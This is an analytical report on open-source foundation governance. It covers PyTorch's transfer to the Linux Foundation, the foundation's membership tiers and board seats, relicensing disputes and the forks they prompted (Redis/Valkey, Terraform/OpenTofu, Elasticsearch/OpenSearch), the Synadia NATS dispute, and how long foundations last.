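The chip makers might have done more work on PyTorch even without the transfer, because interest in AI jumped after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Yue and Nagle therefore compared them with groups that the boom should also have affected. The chip makers' monthly rate rose 9.4 percentage points relative to PyTorch contributors with no known employer, and 11.5 points relative to other outside companies.

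TensorFlow provides a stricter test because Google still controlled it. If the boom had drawn chip makers to AI frameworks in general, they should have pulled ahead of other companies on TensorFlow too. They led by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Subtracting this from the gap on PyTorch leaves an effect of almost 10 points.

Chip makers also don't seem to have taken over work that Meta dropped. Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after it. Outside companies' commits tended to rise and fall in the same areas as Meta's. If those companies had been replacing Meta's work, their commits would have tended to rise where Meta's fell.

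Board seats don't explain the increase. The coefficients imply a rise of 14.7 points for chip makers without a seat on the first board, such as Intel and Apple, and only 5.5 points for those with one. Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and contributed no more than before. Chip makers may therefore have cared more about Meta no longer having the only vote than about having one themselves.

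Nvidia was on the first board but contributed less to PyTorch after the transfer. Yue and Nagle speculate that Nvidia already had considerable influence over the project, because of its years of work on it and the popularity of its chips, and that shared governance diluted this influence. A company with that much influence has less to gain from neutral rules than a smaller competitor does.

### Weak points in the PyTorch evidence

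The increase after the transfer is statistically significant for chip makers but not for outside companies as a group. There was only one transfer, and it affected everyone who worked on PyTorch, so no comparison group was completely unaffected.

The timing is a bigger problem, because most of the chip makers' increase came during the transition, before the public announcement. Yue and Nagle attribute this to the private discussions, but they have no record of which companies Meta had approached. Chip makers that were not on the first board had already increased their monthly rate by almost 10 points by the time of the announcement, and any that hadn't heard about the plan can't have been reacting to it.

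The result is also weaker where the theory should apply most directly. The Linux Foundation took technical control only of PyTorch's main repository, not of the dozens of related ones. For that repository alone, the TensorFlow comparison gives an effect of 6.3 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and no clear effect on the number of commits. Yue and Nagle regard this as equivalent to the main result and argue that outsiders saw the transfer as covering all of PyTorch. But almost all of Google's commits went to a separate repository for its own chips.

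The categories of chip maker and user overlap too. Yue and Nagle classify Amazon as a cloud provider, and therefore a user, although it also makes AI chips that need PyTorch support.

Even a large percentage increase by outside companies adds only modestly to the total. The 964 people in the combined sample made 7.19 per cent of the commits in the data set. Nagle's research lab receives funding from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, although neither had a role in the design, analysis or editorial decisions. Bias is less of a concern because the study found that total participation barely rose, a result that does little to promote foundations.

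The study is good evidence that chip makers increased their work on PyTorch around the time of the transfer, for reasons that didn't apply to TensorFlow. It is weaker evidence that they did so because Meta lost control.

### IBM's Eclipse

IBM let others build on Eclipse, its platform for programming tools, before giving up control. IBM created and paid for Eclipse, and in 2001 released it on terms that let anyone distribute products built on it without paying royalties. It did not hand control to an independent foundation until 2004.

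Karp and O'Mahony (2016), in *Competing on a Common Platform*, describe 40 interviews about the change, including some with people at 18 firms. One participant recalled that some very large companies had refused to be "part of something that IBM controls". These companies already had access rights, so the licence can't have been the obstacle.

*From proprietary to collective governance* (O'Mahony and Karp, 2022) follows Eclipse through four sets of rules. Participation grew as access opened but fell when it became unclear who was leading the platform. Outside firms began leading projects only after governance became collective. Some firms still participated guardedly, in ways that could weaken the platform as well as extend it.

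Eclipse and PyTorch suggest that an open licence is not enough to win a competitor's full commitment. The Eclipse study adds that a company cannot step back without others filling its role. PyTorch may have avoided this problem by keeping its maintainers in place, but it also shared technical leadership less widely than Eclipse did.

The interviews give a better idea of firms' reasons than PyTorch's commit records do, but it is hard to use them to separate the effect of new rules from other changes over the same years, such as improvements in the software. The researchers also interviewed firms that had joined, so they may have missed firms that never did because of IBM's role.

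### When one company employs most of the developers

A sceptic could argue that such neutrality is only nominal, since a project's direction depends on the people who write and approve its code. If most of them work for one company, that company still controls the project, regardless of its charter.

PyTorch is a strong reason to doubt that neutral governance divides control. As of July 2024, almost two years after Meta transferred the project to a foundation, only Meta's employees could merge changes into the code. Meta runs its own systems on the newest version of PyTorch, and the public repository is technically a copy of Meta's internal one. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) cites earlier research that found a similar pattern elsewhere, with a sponsoring firm's employees playing the central roles even when outsiders contribute a lot.

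Osborne (2024) concludes in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* that companies mostly give up control of their projects to achieve other goals, such as lower development costs and influence over industry standards. He examined 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022, using companies' proposals and blog posts, questionnaires from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviews with ten maintainers and two foundation employees. All 16 questionnaire respondents considered attracting new contributors an important reason for the donation, and 81 per cent said the same of open governance.

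One maintainer, who worked on a tool called Elyra, said that donated projects "are still driven by the main inventors". In his view, open governance meant mainly that more people gave feedback. Another maintainer described the donation as a trade in which his company gave up full control and hoped a community would help it achieve its own goals.

Other interviews suggest that ownership matters to outsiders even if the developers stay the same. A maintainer of Ludwig, another AI tool, said that companies prefer not to contribute to projects that potential competitors started, because they don't trust them to be fully open. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a data-science tool, worried less about hold-up than about what would happen if the tool's development team disappeared. A foundation can help with that by keeping a project open to new maintainers.

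All of the companies in Osborne's sample had chosen to donate, and maintainers of only 16 of the 43 projects answered the questionnaire, none of them from PyTorch. Osborne worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. The interviews help explain what donors hoped for, but they can't show how often outsiders gained real influence.

Anthropic's donation of the Model Context Protocol is a more recent test. According to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), the project still has no mechanism for removing its two lead maintainers, and only they can propose changes to its governance. The Agentic AI Foundation's charter also lets Anthropic, Block or OpenAI veto structural amendments during a three-year start-up period. This is neutral in the narrow sense that none of the three can impose a change that another opposes, but it offers little to a newcomer that wants different rules.

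As long as Meta and the chip makers want the same thing, it makes little difference who merges the code, because Meta has no reason to reject a useful change. Formal control can still matter a good deal if their interests diverge, for example if Meta wants to drop support for a rival's chip. Before the transfer, the chip's maker could have started a fork, but under a different name and probably with few users. Now the PyTorch Foundation manages the project's website and code repository, and AMD, Google and Nvidia are on its board. If Meta abused its position, these companies could try to continue the official project without Meta.

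That would be slow and expensive, since Meta's engineers know much of the code best. But the possibility makes a threat from Meta less credible, and a chip maker needs that assurance before it invests. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that the issues brought to the board included support for various chips.

This protection covers some decisions better than others. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a study of licence changes and other problems in open-source data software, considers projects in which one company employs every maintainer. A foundation's charter can prevent that company from moving later versions to more restrictive terms, but the company can still choose which features to publish and which to keep for its commercial product.

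The chip makers' behaviour somewhat supports the case for formal control. They had the most to lose from a change of direction, and they did more work on PyTorch even though Meta's employees still merged every change. The foundation's creation would have given them no reason to do so if they had thought it meaningless, but the increase started early, which leaves room for other explanations. Yue and Nagle report no case in which the board overruled Meta, so their study can't show how much the formal rules would matter in an open dispute.

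## What membership tiers buy

A company usually has to pay for a vote on how a foundation spends its money. In the Linux Foundation, annual dues determine a company's class of membership, which determines the company's part in choosing the board. Nobody has to pay dues to use the software or propose a change to it.

### Seats on the Linux Foundation's board

The Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024) create three voting classes, and the Linux Foundation's *Membership Agreement* (2020) sets the fees.

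| Class | Annual fee | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $500,000 | Each member appoints one, up to 20 in all |
| Gold | $100,000 | The class elects three |
| Silver | $5,000 to $20,000, by number of employees | The class elects one |
| Associate (nonprofits and public bodies) | None | None |

*The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a May 2026 Linux Foundation document covering a fund for a payments standard, lists the same fees. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*, from early 2016, also gives these amounts. The list price of a seat therefore seems to have stayed the same for ten years, so inflation has made it cheaper in real terms.

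A platinum member's director must be one of its employees, officers or directors, and the company can replace that person at any time. If 20 platinum members already have seats, a newcomer has to wait for one to leave or give up its seat. The Linux Foundation (2026) named only 13 platinum members when Google renewed its membership that February, so the limit isn't an immediate problem.

A company can't buy extra votes by paying several times. Companies under common ownership may together have at most two people on the board, and only one from any class. The bylaws require directors to act in what they reasonably believe to be the foundation's best interests, although a director whose employer can replace them at will has a reason to consider the employer's interests too.

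The board can appoint up to five at-large directors, who don't represent a class of member. One must come from the Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers. Directors from the three paying classes must always outnumber the at-large directors, which guarantees companies a majority. The Linux Foundation's 2025 annual report lists 23 people on the board, at least 13 from platinum members and three from gold members.

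### What a fund's governing board decides

Each directed fund has its own fees and governing board. One such fund, LF Networking, supports software that moves data across telephone, cloud and corporate networks. Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *The LF Networking Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, each platinum member appoints one person to the fund's board, up to 28. Gold members elect one representative for every three gold members, up to three representatives, and silver members together elect one.

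Up to three other people have votes. One represents the fund's Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates its projects, and another represents the developers, who elect one of their own from board-approved nominees. The board can also give a seat to a member company that has done a lot for the fund but has no representative. A full board would have 35 votes, 28 of them from platinum members. Most decisions at a meeting need two thirds of the votes, or 24 if everyone votes. The platinum members could therefore pass a decision on their own, and any 12 of them could block one.

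The board sets spending priorities and approves the yearly budget and staffing plan. Every platinum and gold member has a vote on the marketing council, which drafts the marketing plan for the board to approve. The board handles legal matters with the Linux Foundation and can consult a legal committee of board members and their lawyers. That committee must also be satisfied with a project's licensing before the fund takes on the project.

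The board has two powers that are more closely related to engineering. It chooses which projects the fund supports and can drop them later. It can also set up conformance programmes, which test whether a product works as a project specifies.

Each project's own charter covers its engineering. Typically, a technical steering committee of developers makes the engineering decisions, such as which changes to accept and who may merge them. If a networking project's committee wants a laboratory to test its software on real equipment, it can decide which tests the code must pass, but the governing board decides whether to pay for the laboratory. A project that objects to the budget can go to the fund's treasurer and then to the finance committee, which consists of board members.

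### A worked bill

Suppose a company with 12,000 employees wants to join the Linux Foundation and LF Networking. At the prices that LF Networking publishes, it could choose among these combinations:

| Linux Foundation class | LF Networking class | Yearly cost | What the company can vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver ($20,000) | Silver ($75,000) | $95,000 | The election of one director to each board |
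| Silver ($20,000) | Gold ($125,000) | $145,000 | The election of one foundation director and up to three fund directors |
| Silver ($20,000) | Platinum ($250,000) | $270,000 | The election of one foundation director, and all fund board decisions |
| Platinum ($500,000) | Platinum ($250,000) | $750,000 | All decisions of both boards |

A company that chose the third combination would commit to paying at least $540,000, because platinum membership of the fund has an initial two-year term and dues are not refundable.

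A company with 80 employees could join both bodies as a silver member for $10,000 a year. It would have the same votes as the larger company that pays $95,000, because only the silver fee rises with headcount. A seat of its own would be harder to afford, because moving from silver to platinum in the fund would cost it another $245,000 a year, compared with $175,000 for the larger company.

Dues also buy benefits unrelated to governance. Platinum and gold members of LF Networking can get up to 50 training vouchers, each good for a year of online courses or a discount on a taught course. The Agentic AI Foundation offers its platinum members 100 vouchers, invitations to give keynote talks, and access to a programme meant to deter lawsuits from companies that own patents but don't make products.

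### How tiers help to hold a coalition together

Tiers let LF Networking collect more from companies with more at stake while keeping a cheap way in for the rest. If it charged everyone $95,000, most small companies would probably stay out, and if it charged everyone $10,000, it would raise much less from the large ones. The Agentic AI Foundation follows the same pattern. According to its *Members*, the eight platinum places, at $350,000 each, are no longer available. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that four of the newcomers that spring joined at the gold level, 27 at silver and 12 as associates, who pay nothing.

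Board seats also give companies a reason to keep paying. A firm that stops paying dues can still use the software, but it loses its vote. Under the Linux Foundation's bylaws, a platinum member's director leaves the board as soon as the membership ends. A seat is therefore one of the private benefits that can make contributing more attractive than free riding. LF Networking strengthens this incentive by offering vacant platinum places first to its longest-standing gold members.

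A seat's value depends on the company. A telephone operator that plans to run its network on the fund's software for ten years might easily justify $250,000 a year for a say in which projects survive. A company that uses one small component probably couldn't, and has little reason to pay more than the silver fee.

However, a company with a large stake can choose whether to pay more. The 2025 annual report lists AMD, Apple and Amazon Web Services as silver members, at a list price of $20,000 a year each. Yet AMD was one of the largest contributors to the Linux kernel that year. Amazon Web Services became a platinum member in 2026, raising its yearly fee from $20,000 to $500,000, but the bylaws did not require it to.

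A company's membership class in the parent foundation is also a poor guide to its total spending. Google belongs to 39 foundations within the Linux Foundation, and many of these charge their own dues. Wages for engineers who work on the code add to the total.

### The case that influence is for sale

Board votes aren't proportional to the money members pay. Philippe Ombredanne, whose company nexB was a silver member, observed in AboutCode's *What are the membership levels in the Linux Foundation?* that one platinum member has as much influence on the board as all the silver members together. The silver class now probably includes well over a thousand companies. A thousand of them paying the minimum fee would contribute $5 million a year and elect one director, while ten platinum members would contribute the same amount and appoint ten directors.

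The 13 platinum members named in February 2026 would together pay $6.5 million a year at list prices, about 5 per cent of the $133.3 million that the Linux Foundation expected from memberships and donations in 2025. Yet these companies supplied most of the board. They also pay into directed funds, so their share of the income is larger than 5 per cent, but those payments don't buy more seats on the parent board.

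The best-known dispute over the board's make-up concerns individual members' right to choose directors. Until January 2016, anyone could join the Linux Foundation for $99 a year, and these members chose two at-large directors. The Register's *Linux Foundation quietly scraps individual memberships* (2016) reports that the foundation then, without an announcement, removed that right from its bylaws and began calling the members "supporters". The Register learned of the change after a member asked why his recurring payment had stopped.

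The timing made people suspicious because Karen Sandler, who ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, had announced a few months earlier that she would stand for the board. Her organisation was funding a lawsuit that accused VMware, a corporate member of the foundation, of breaking the GPL, Linux's licence. LWN's *Garrett: Linux Foundation quietly drops community representation* (2016) reports that the developer Matthew Garrett suspected a connection. The Register quotes his blog post, in which he wrote that community members produce significant parts of Linux and the software it depends on, but "now have no representation in the Linux Foundation".

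Jim Zemlin replied on the Linux Foundation's website that the board still had the same members and the same ratio of corporate to community directors. The board had kept the two directors who held the individual members' seats, and kernel developers still chose a director from among themselves. Garrett's statement was therefore too strong, and he had mentioned the developers' seat in the same post.

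But Zemlin's reply didn't address who would choose the other two directors in future. That power had passed from the individual members to the board, where companies had a majority. Datamation's *Is the Linux community under-represented in the Linux Foundation?* criticised both men, Garrett for his rash wording and Zemlin for doing little to answer the underlying complaint. It also argued that the foundation's work, such as paying Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, benefits the community regardless of who votes.

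Some evidence supports a less suspicious explanation. Grant Likely, who held the kernel developers' seat on the board at the time, voted for the change. In *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws*, Likely (2016) wrote that the board had discussed it for years and that individual membership wasn't working well as a way to represent developers. He didn't explain why, but one obvious weakness is that a person could buy a vote for $99 without having written any code. Likely got his own seat through an election among developers. According to Garrett (2016), in *Zemlin on the Linux Foundation's by-law changes*, people at a kernel developers' event elected him to the Technical Advisory Board, which then made him its chair, and the chair conventionally got that seat.

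None of this shows why the board acted when it did. Two directors could not have outvoted the companies, so the change had little effect on the balance of votes. But it removed the only directors whom people outside the corporate membership could elect directly, and the board could do this without asking those voters. Whatever the board's motive, that supports the critics' broader complaint.

### Whether dues buy control of the code

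Defenders of paid seats reply that money doesn't buy the right to merge code. A volunteer or a silver member's engineer can become a maintainer, while a platinum member's director may have no commit access. The charters support this for individual changes, but they differ in how much technical influence they give the top tier.

| Fund | Top-tier fee | Technical influence that comes with the fee |
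|---|---|---|
| x402 Foundation | $200,000 | None through the governing board |
| LF Networking | $250,000 | A vote on which projects to support, and at first a seat on the technical council |
| Agentic AI Foundation | $350,000 | A say in the approval of new technical projects |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | $60,000 | A vote on which projects to admit, and a seat on the technical council |

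The x402 charter most clearly separates board membership from technical control, giving its governing board no "rights, responsibilities or decision-making power" over the technical project's decisions and direction. In addition to paying, a company seeking a top-tier board seat must show a substantial investment in the standard, such as assigning two full-time engineers to it. Lower-tier members share one seat, and a company can nominate someone for it only after making at least three technical contributions in six months. The board chooses among the nominees, so top-tier companies can largely decide who represents the others.

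Under the Linux Foundation's charter for the Confidential Computing Consortium, only premier members appoint voting members of the technical council, while the developers who maintain its projects can only observe. The council doesn't merge code, but it recommends which projects should get resources. LF Networking's charter was more balanced. Its technical council began with representatives from both platinum members and the larger projects, and could later change its own composition with the board's consent.

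These powers can affect the code indirectly. Suppose two projects in a fund offer competing ways to manage a network, and several platinum members sell products based on one of them. Those members couldn't make the other project accept a harmful change, but they could vote to spend less on it or drop it from the fund, and it would then have to find support elsewhere. The charters contain some protection, such as the two-thirds rule in LF Networking and the Linux Foundation's final authority over money, but neither would necessarily stop a large group of companies with the same goal.

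It is difficult to tell how often this happens. LF Networking's board meets in private unless it decides otherwise, and the charters describe the board's powers but not how members have used them.

Companies probably influence the code more by employing developers than by paying dues. A company that wants its changes accepted can hire a project's maintainers or pay its own engineers to become maintainers, as Meta did on a large scale with PyTorch. The fund charters limit how many board seats a company can hold, but not how many of a project's developers it can employ.

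## Public outputs, forks and how long foundations last

A company that leaves a foundation loses its votes, but it can't withdraw its engineers' contributions. Released code is a public output, meaning that non-members may use it on the same terms as members. Anyone with a copy can keep using, changing and distributing that version under the licence it came with. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to write another version, and not every licence requires a new version to be published on the same terms.

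### Who can relicense the next version

Relicensing means releasing later versions of a project under different, usually more restrictive, licence terms. In February 2021, Elastic stopped offering new versions of its search engine, Elasticsearch, under the Apache License. Version 7.10.2 stayed available under the old terms, and two months later Amazon used it to start a fork, OpenSearch, according to Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024).

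Elastic complained that Amazon was profiting from Elasticsearch without contributing enough. HashiCorp, which owns the cloud-management tool Terraform, and Redis, which owns the Redis database, later defended their own licence changes in similar terms. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Freeriding and Rebellion*, studied all three cases and found that the companies used accusations of free riding to justify changing the rules on their own.

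Whether a company can close later versions of a project depends partly on who owns the copyright. Under a reciprocal licence such as the GPL, it can do so only if it owns all the code or has permission from everyone who owns the rest. Linux has so many copyright owners that no company could realistically get permission from all of them.

A company can also ask contributors for rights to their code before accepting it. Copyright assignment transfers ownership to the company, while a contributor licence agreement usually leaves ownership with the contributor but grants broad rights, which may include the right to release the code under other licence terms. Some projects ask only for a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors confirm that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Foster considers contributor licence agreements probably the biggest warning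 sign that a company might relicense a project. An agreement with a foundation is less worrying, because no single company holds the rights.

*Why Memory Components Fail* traces every licence change in its catalogue to a company that had collected contributors' rights in this way. That probably overstates the importance of the agreements, because a permissive licence already lets anyone change the code and sell the result on restrictive terms, as long as they keep the original notices. Most foundations choose permissive licences, so the trademark often matters more than the copyright. The trademark's owner decides which version can use the project's name. Valkey's *History* explains that the developers who continued Redis under its old licence had to find a new name because the company owned "Redis". If a foundation had owned the trademark, the company would have had to rename its own version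 instead.

Foundation projects seem safer for users. *Why Memory Components Fail* covers 105 data and AI tools from 2018 to May 2026 and counts harmful events, such as a restrictive new licence or the removal of features from the open version. It found at least one such event at 23 of 61 projects controlled by a single company, but at only 2 of 43 foundation projects. None of the 43 moved to a restrictive licence. However, companies that expect to restrict a project later may be less willing to donate it, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of joining a foundation.

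One of the two exceptions was Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs in a data centre. It belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation, but the company Buoyant employs all of Linkerd's core maintainers. In February 2024 Buoyant stopped publishing stable releases for free and offered them only in its commercial product. The source code stayed open, so Buoyant did not break the licence or CNCF's charter. Anyone who wanted a dependable version without paying had to prepare and test it themselves.

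### How the threat to fork works

A company that controls a project can take advantage of companies that have already built products on it, and their best defence is often a credible threat to fork the last open version. Suppose four cloud providers sell services based on a database, and its owner starts charging each of them 6 a year for new versions. Maintaining a fork would cost 16 a year, so a provider acting alone would rather pay the fee. But if all four share the work, each pays 4 for maintenance and 1 for coordination, which is 1 less than the fee. The owner then gets no fees and loses the providers' contributions. If it expects this, it does better to keep the old licence or charge less than 5.

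The threat to fork is less credible if outsiders barely know the code, because a fork would cost them more to maintain. If it cost 24 a year, each of the four providers would pay 7 including coordination, so all four would accept the fee of 6. Outsiders also have to organise quickly, which is easier if an existing foundation can hold the new project's name and money. Six developers from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent started the Redis fork Valkey inside the Linux Foundation, which announced it eight days after Redis changed its licence.

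Every open-source licence guarantees the right to fork, as Nyman points out in a study of a fork of the database MySQL, but developers rarely use it because forks duplicate work and cause conflict. The right may still influence projects, since a threat to fork can succeed without anyone forking, which makes its effect hard to measure.

A project's leader can lose its developers and corporate users by changing the licence. In 2004 XFree86, which provided the basic graphics for Linux desktops, adopted a licence that was incompatible with the GPL. Its developers and the companies that used it backed a fork, X.org, and XFree86 ended up abandoned. But a company can sometimes relicense without prompting a fork. MongoDB did so in 2018, when it moved its database to a restrictive licence, according to Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*.

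### Three projects and their forks

The possibility of a fork didn't deter Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis from adopting more restrictive licenses. Foster's 2024 study compares how the original projects and their forks fared: Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, Terraform and OpenTofu, and Redis and Valkey.

Foster counted commits to each project's main repository and identified contributors' employers from GitHub profiles and email addresses. Foster then searched by hand for the employers of frequent contributors that were still unknown. Frequent contributors made at least ten commits in the period to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to one of the other four projects. The table gives frequent contributors' shares of all commits to the original projects, with the number of people in brackets.

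| Project and period | Owner's employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before relicensing | 92% (67) | 1% (3) |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 91% (65) | 1% (2) |
| Terraform, year before relicensing | 82% (21) | 1% (2) |
| Terraform, year after | 91% (24) | 1% (2) |
| Redis, year before relicensing | 28% (6) | 54% (12) |
| Redis, six months after | 74% (7) | 0% (0) |

Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost no outside contributors to lose when their licenses changed. Redis had 12 frequent outside contributors, including people from Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, and they made almost twice as many commits as the company's own six frequent contributors. A few of the 12 made a handful of commits after the license change, probably to finish work in progress, and then stopped.

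The accusation of free riding therefore doesn't fit Redis well. Redis employees did add more lines of code than outsiders did, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. The outsiders' work also hadn't given them control. Only two of the project's five maintainers worked outside the company, according to Techzine's *Valkey, the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*.

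Foster's counts for the forks show how much each one depended on its largest contributor.

| Fork and period | Largest contributor | Its frequent contributors | Other frequent contributors | Its share of frequent contributors' commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch, first year | Amazon | 7 | 2 | 69% |
| OpenSearch, year to September 2024 | Amazon | 40 | 6 | 79% |
| OpenTofu, first year | Spacelift | 10 | 21 | 61% |
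| Valkey, first six months | Amazon | 13 | 16 | 34% |

OpenTofu's 31 frequent contributors worked for 11 organisations, and Valkey's 29 worked for 10. Both forks started inside the Linux Foundation, whereas Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024. Foster concludes that the forks that began under a foundation drew contributors from more organisations than OpenSearch or the original projects did.

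The difference in OpenSearch's case is partly an effect of the method, because its contributors needed twice as many commits to be counted. The difference also doesn't show that a foundation attracts more companies. Amazon started OpenSearch alone to keep selling a service, while groups of companies started the other two, and such a group has an obvious reason to choose a neutral foundation. Foster reports that OpenSearch was becoming more diverse under Amazon, as the share of added lines from Amazon's frequent contributors fell from 80 per cent to 63 per cent. Measured by commits, however, Amazon's position among frequent contributors grew stronger.

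Previous experience with the code mattered less than one might expect. None of OpenTofu's frequent contributors had worked on Terraform, yet they kept the fork going. By comparison, 18 of Valkey's 29 frequent contributors had worked on Redis. But OpenTofu is more vulnerable than Valkey to the loss of one company, because Spacelift supplied well over half of OpenTofu's work.

### The six projects since then

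Two of the three owners have gone back to open-source licensing. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025. The AGPL is a reciprocal licence that also applies to software offered as an online service, so it is less attractive to cloud providers than the permissive licences the two companies had dropped. *Why Memory Components Fail* lists no return to open-source licensing for Terraform, whose owner, HashiCorp, became part of IBM in February 2025.

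Redis changed course on licensing 13 months after the Valkey fork, as one would expect if forks put pressure on owners. Elastic took more than three years, so the evidence that OpenSearch put pressure on it is weaker. Either company may instead have found that relicensing didn't pay. Foster cites an analysis of several vendors, including some of these, that found no evidence that their financial results improved.

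OpenSearch moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, less than three weeks after Elastic's change. In 2026 Foster reported that both the relicensed projects and their forks had kept users, but that the relicensed projects had lost some, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how often people bookmarked or copied the projects on GitHub.

Competing companies have kept contributing to Valkey so far. In its first year, 52 people at 13 companies each made at least five commits. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of the previous year. Amazon had the most contributors, with 30, but Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google each had at least three. Redis was hardly in decline, however. Its original author had returned as a key contributor, and Valkey's lead was typically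 fewer than ten active contributors a month. Amazon and Google are RedMonk customers, though the commit records are public.

### Synadia's attempt to take back NATS

In 2025 the company Synadia tried to withdraw NATS, a project it had donated to the foundation CNCF in 2018. NATS passes messages between programs. Its creator, Derek Collison, runs Synadia.

According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Synadia's lawyers demanded the project's web domain and code repository within two weeks. Synadia planned to put the NATS server under the Business Source License, which HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform. Under that licence, anyone can read the code, but commercial use is restricted for up to four years, after which the code moves to an open licence.

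CNCF's charter requires donors to transfer a project's trademarks to the Linux Foundation. Synadia had promised in writing to do so, but a dispute with Major League Baseball over the Washington Nationals' nickname, the "Nats", delayed the transfer. CNCF paid lawyers to help with the dispute and, after it ended, reimbursed Synadia $10,000 for its registration costs, but Synadia still didn't transfer the trademarks. In 2025 Synadia argued that the trademarks entitled it to the domain and repository, which CNCF had managed since the donation.

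*Why Memory Components Fail* cites the Synadia case as evidence that a trademark transfer protects a project from relicensing, but Synadia hadn't transferred its trademarks. CNCF was able to refuse because it already controlled the domain and repository. It also asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations.

In *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io*, Collison (2025) replied that Synadia had never considered relicensing all the code and would keep a version of the server under the Apache License. He wrote that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97 per cent of contributions to the server, and that the most active outside contributor ranked 22nd. CNCF pointed to more than 700 other organisations that had contributed to NATS. Both figures may be right, because many organisations can each contribute very little, and Synadia's figure covers only the server.

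Synadia's figure exposed a weakness in CNCF's position. CNCF could keep the name and the repository, but it couldn't make Synadia's engineers stay, and it was already appealing for new maintainers. heise online's opinion piece *Is a split imminent?* noted that NATS was still at CNCF's intermediate "Incubating" level after seven years and that CNCF had failed to broaden its community.

CNCF and Synadia settled their dispute on 1 May 2025. Synadia agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation, while CNCF would keep the domain and repositories, and NATS would stay under the Apache License (CNCF, 2025). Synadia could still sell a closed fork under a new name. The company Grafana had earlier forked Cortex, another CNCF project, under the name Mimir.

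Collison told Runtime that "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness" were not worth it (*How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*). By 13 May he was writing about the restricted fork in the past tense. In *Synadia and the NATS project* (2025), he said that after a lot of feedback from customers and partners, the company would instead sell security, monitoring and management tools that work with NATS.

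The donor, Synadia, failed to take the project back, but the case is a weak precedent because no court decided whether the charter bound Synadia. Objections from users and customers may have mattered as much as the legal position. A foundation could avoid most of this uncertainty by obtaining a project's trademarks before accepting the project.

### Three kinds of durability

A foundation can last in three ways. Its code can stay usable and maintained, the organisation can survive with enough money to do its job, or rivals can keep contributing. A lasting collaboration requires the third. The NATS code has survived, and so has CNCF as an organisation, but Synadia's figures suggest that rivals never did much of the work on the NATS server.

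The Linux Foundation came out of a troubled organisation. Open Source Development Labs, a consortium that paid Linus Torvalds to work on Linux, cut a third of its staff in December 2006, lost its chief executive and scaled back its technical work, according to Shankland (2006), in *Linux Lab Cuts Staff, Focuses on Legal Issues*. The next month it agreed to merge with the Free Standards Group, which developed common standards for Linux, to form the Linux Foundation. Babcock (2007), in *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel*, reported that the two groups had overlapping sponsors and goals.

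The two organisations' work continued after they merged into a new foundation. They pooled their members, and the executive staff came largely from the Free Standards Group, according to Stoughton (2007), in *Liaison Report*. The new foundation took over paying Torvalds and managing the Linux trademark. In *Joining Forces*, written at the time, a director of the Free Standards Group expected little effect on daily kernel maintenance. Torvalds said he just sat in his basement and did technical management.

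Rivals have kept contributing too. The founding platinum members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, HP, IBM, Intel, NEC, Novell and Oracle. Almost two decades later, Intel and its competitor AMD were both among the kernel's largest contributors. This is a success by all three standards, but the foundation deserves only part of the credit, because Torvalds led the kernel long before the merger and companies pay most kernel developers directly.

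The Symbian Foundation, set up around an operating system for mobile phones, was much less durable. In June 2008 Nokia announced that it would buy the 52 per cent of Symbian it didn't own, set up the foundation and make the software open source (Nokia, 2008). By November 2010 several big companies had decided to leave, "taking their funding with them", as a Nokia executive put it. The foundation's director blamed a "seismic change in the mobile market" and a change of focus among board members that funded the foundation, according to The Fonecast's *Nokia taking over Symbian development, leaving the Foundation to handle licensing* (2010).

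The code survived the departures because Nokia continued to develop it, but the collaboration among rivals ended, leaving Nokia in charge. The Symbian Foundation closed its websites, including those for developers, on 17 December 2010, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Symbian Foundation to Shut Down Websites*. It continued to exist as what it called "a licensing entity with no permanent staff".

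Better governance would probably not have saved the Symbian Foundation, because phone makers had little reason to pay for Symbian once they planned to sell phones with other software, however fairly the foundation treated them. The open licence also made it easy to leave. Nokia had the most to lose, so it carried on alone, like the last contributor in the free-riding example.

OpenStack lies in between. Its code and its foundation both survived the loss of more than half of the companies that contributed to the code. The foundation, which became the Open Infrastructure Foundation in 2020, gave up its independence in 2025 to join the Linux Foundation. Both boards approved the move unanimously, as Price (2025) announced that March. OpenStack's backers had considered joining the Linux Foundation before they set up their own foundation in 2012, according to GIXtools' *At long last, OpenStack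 (now known as OpenInfra Foundation) joins Linux Foundation*.

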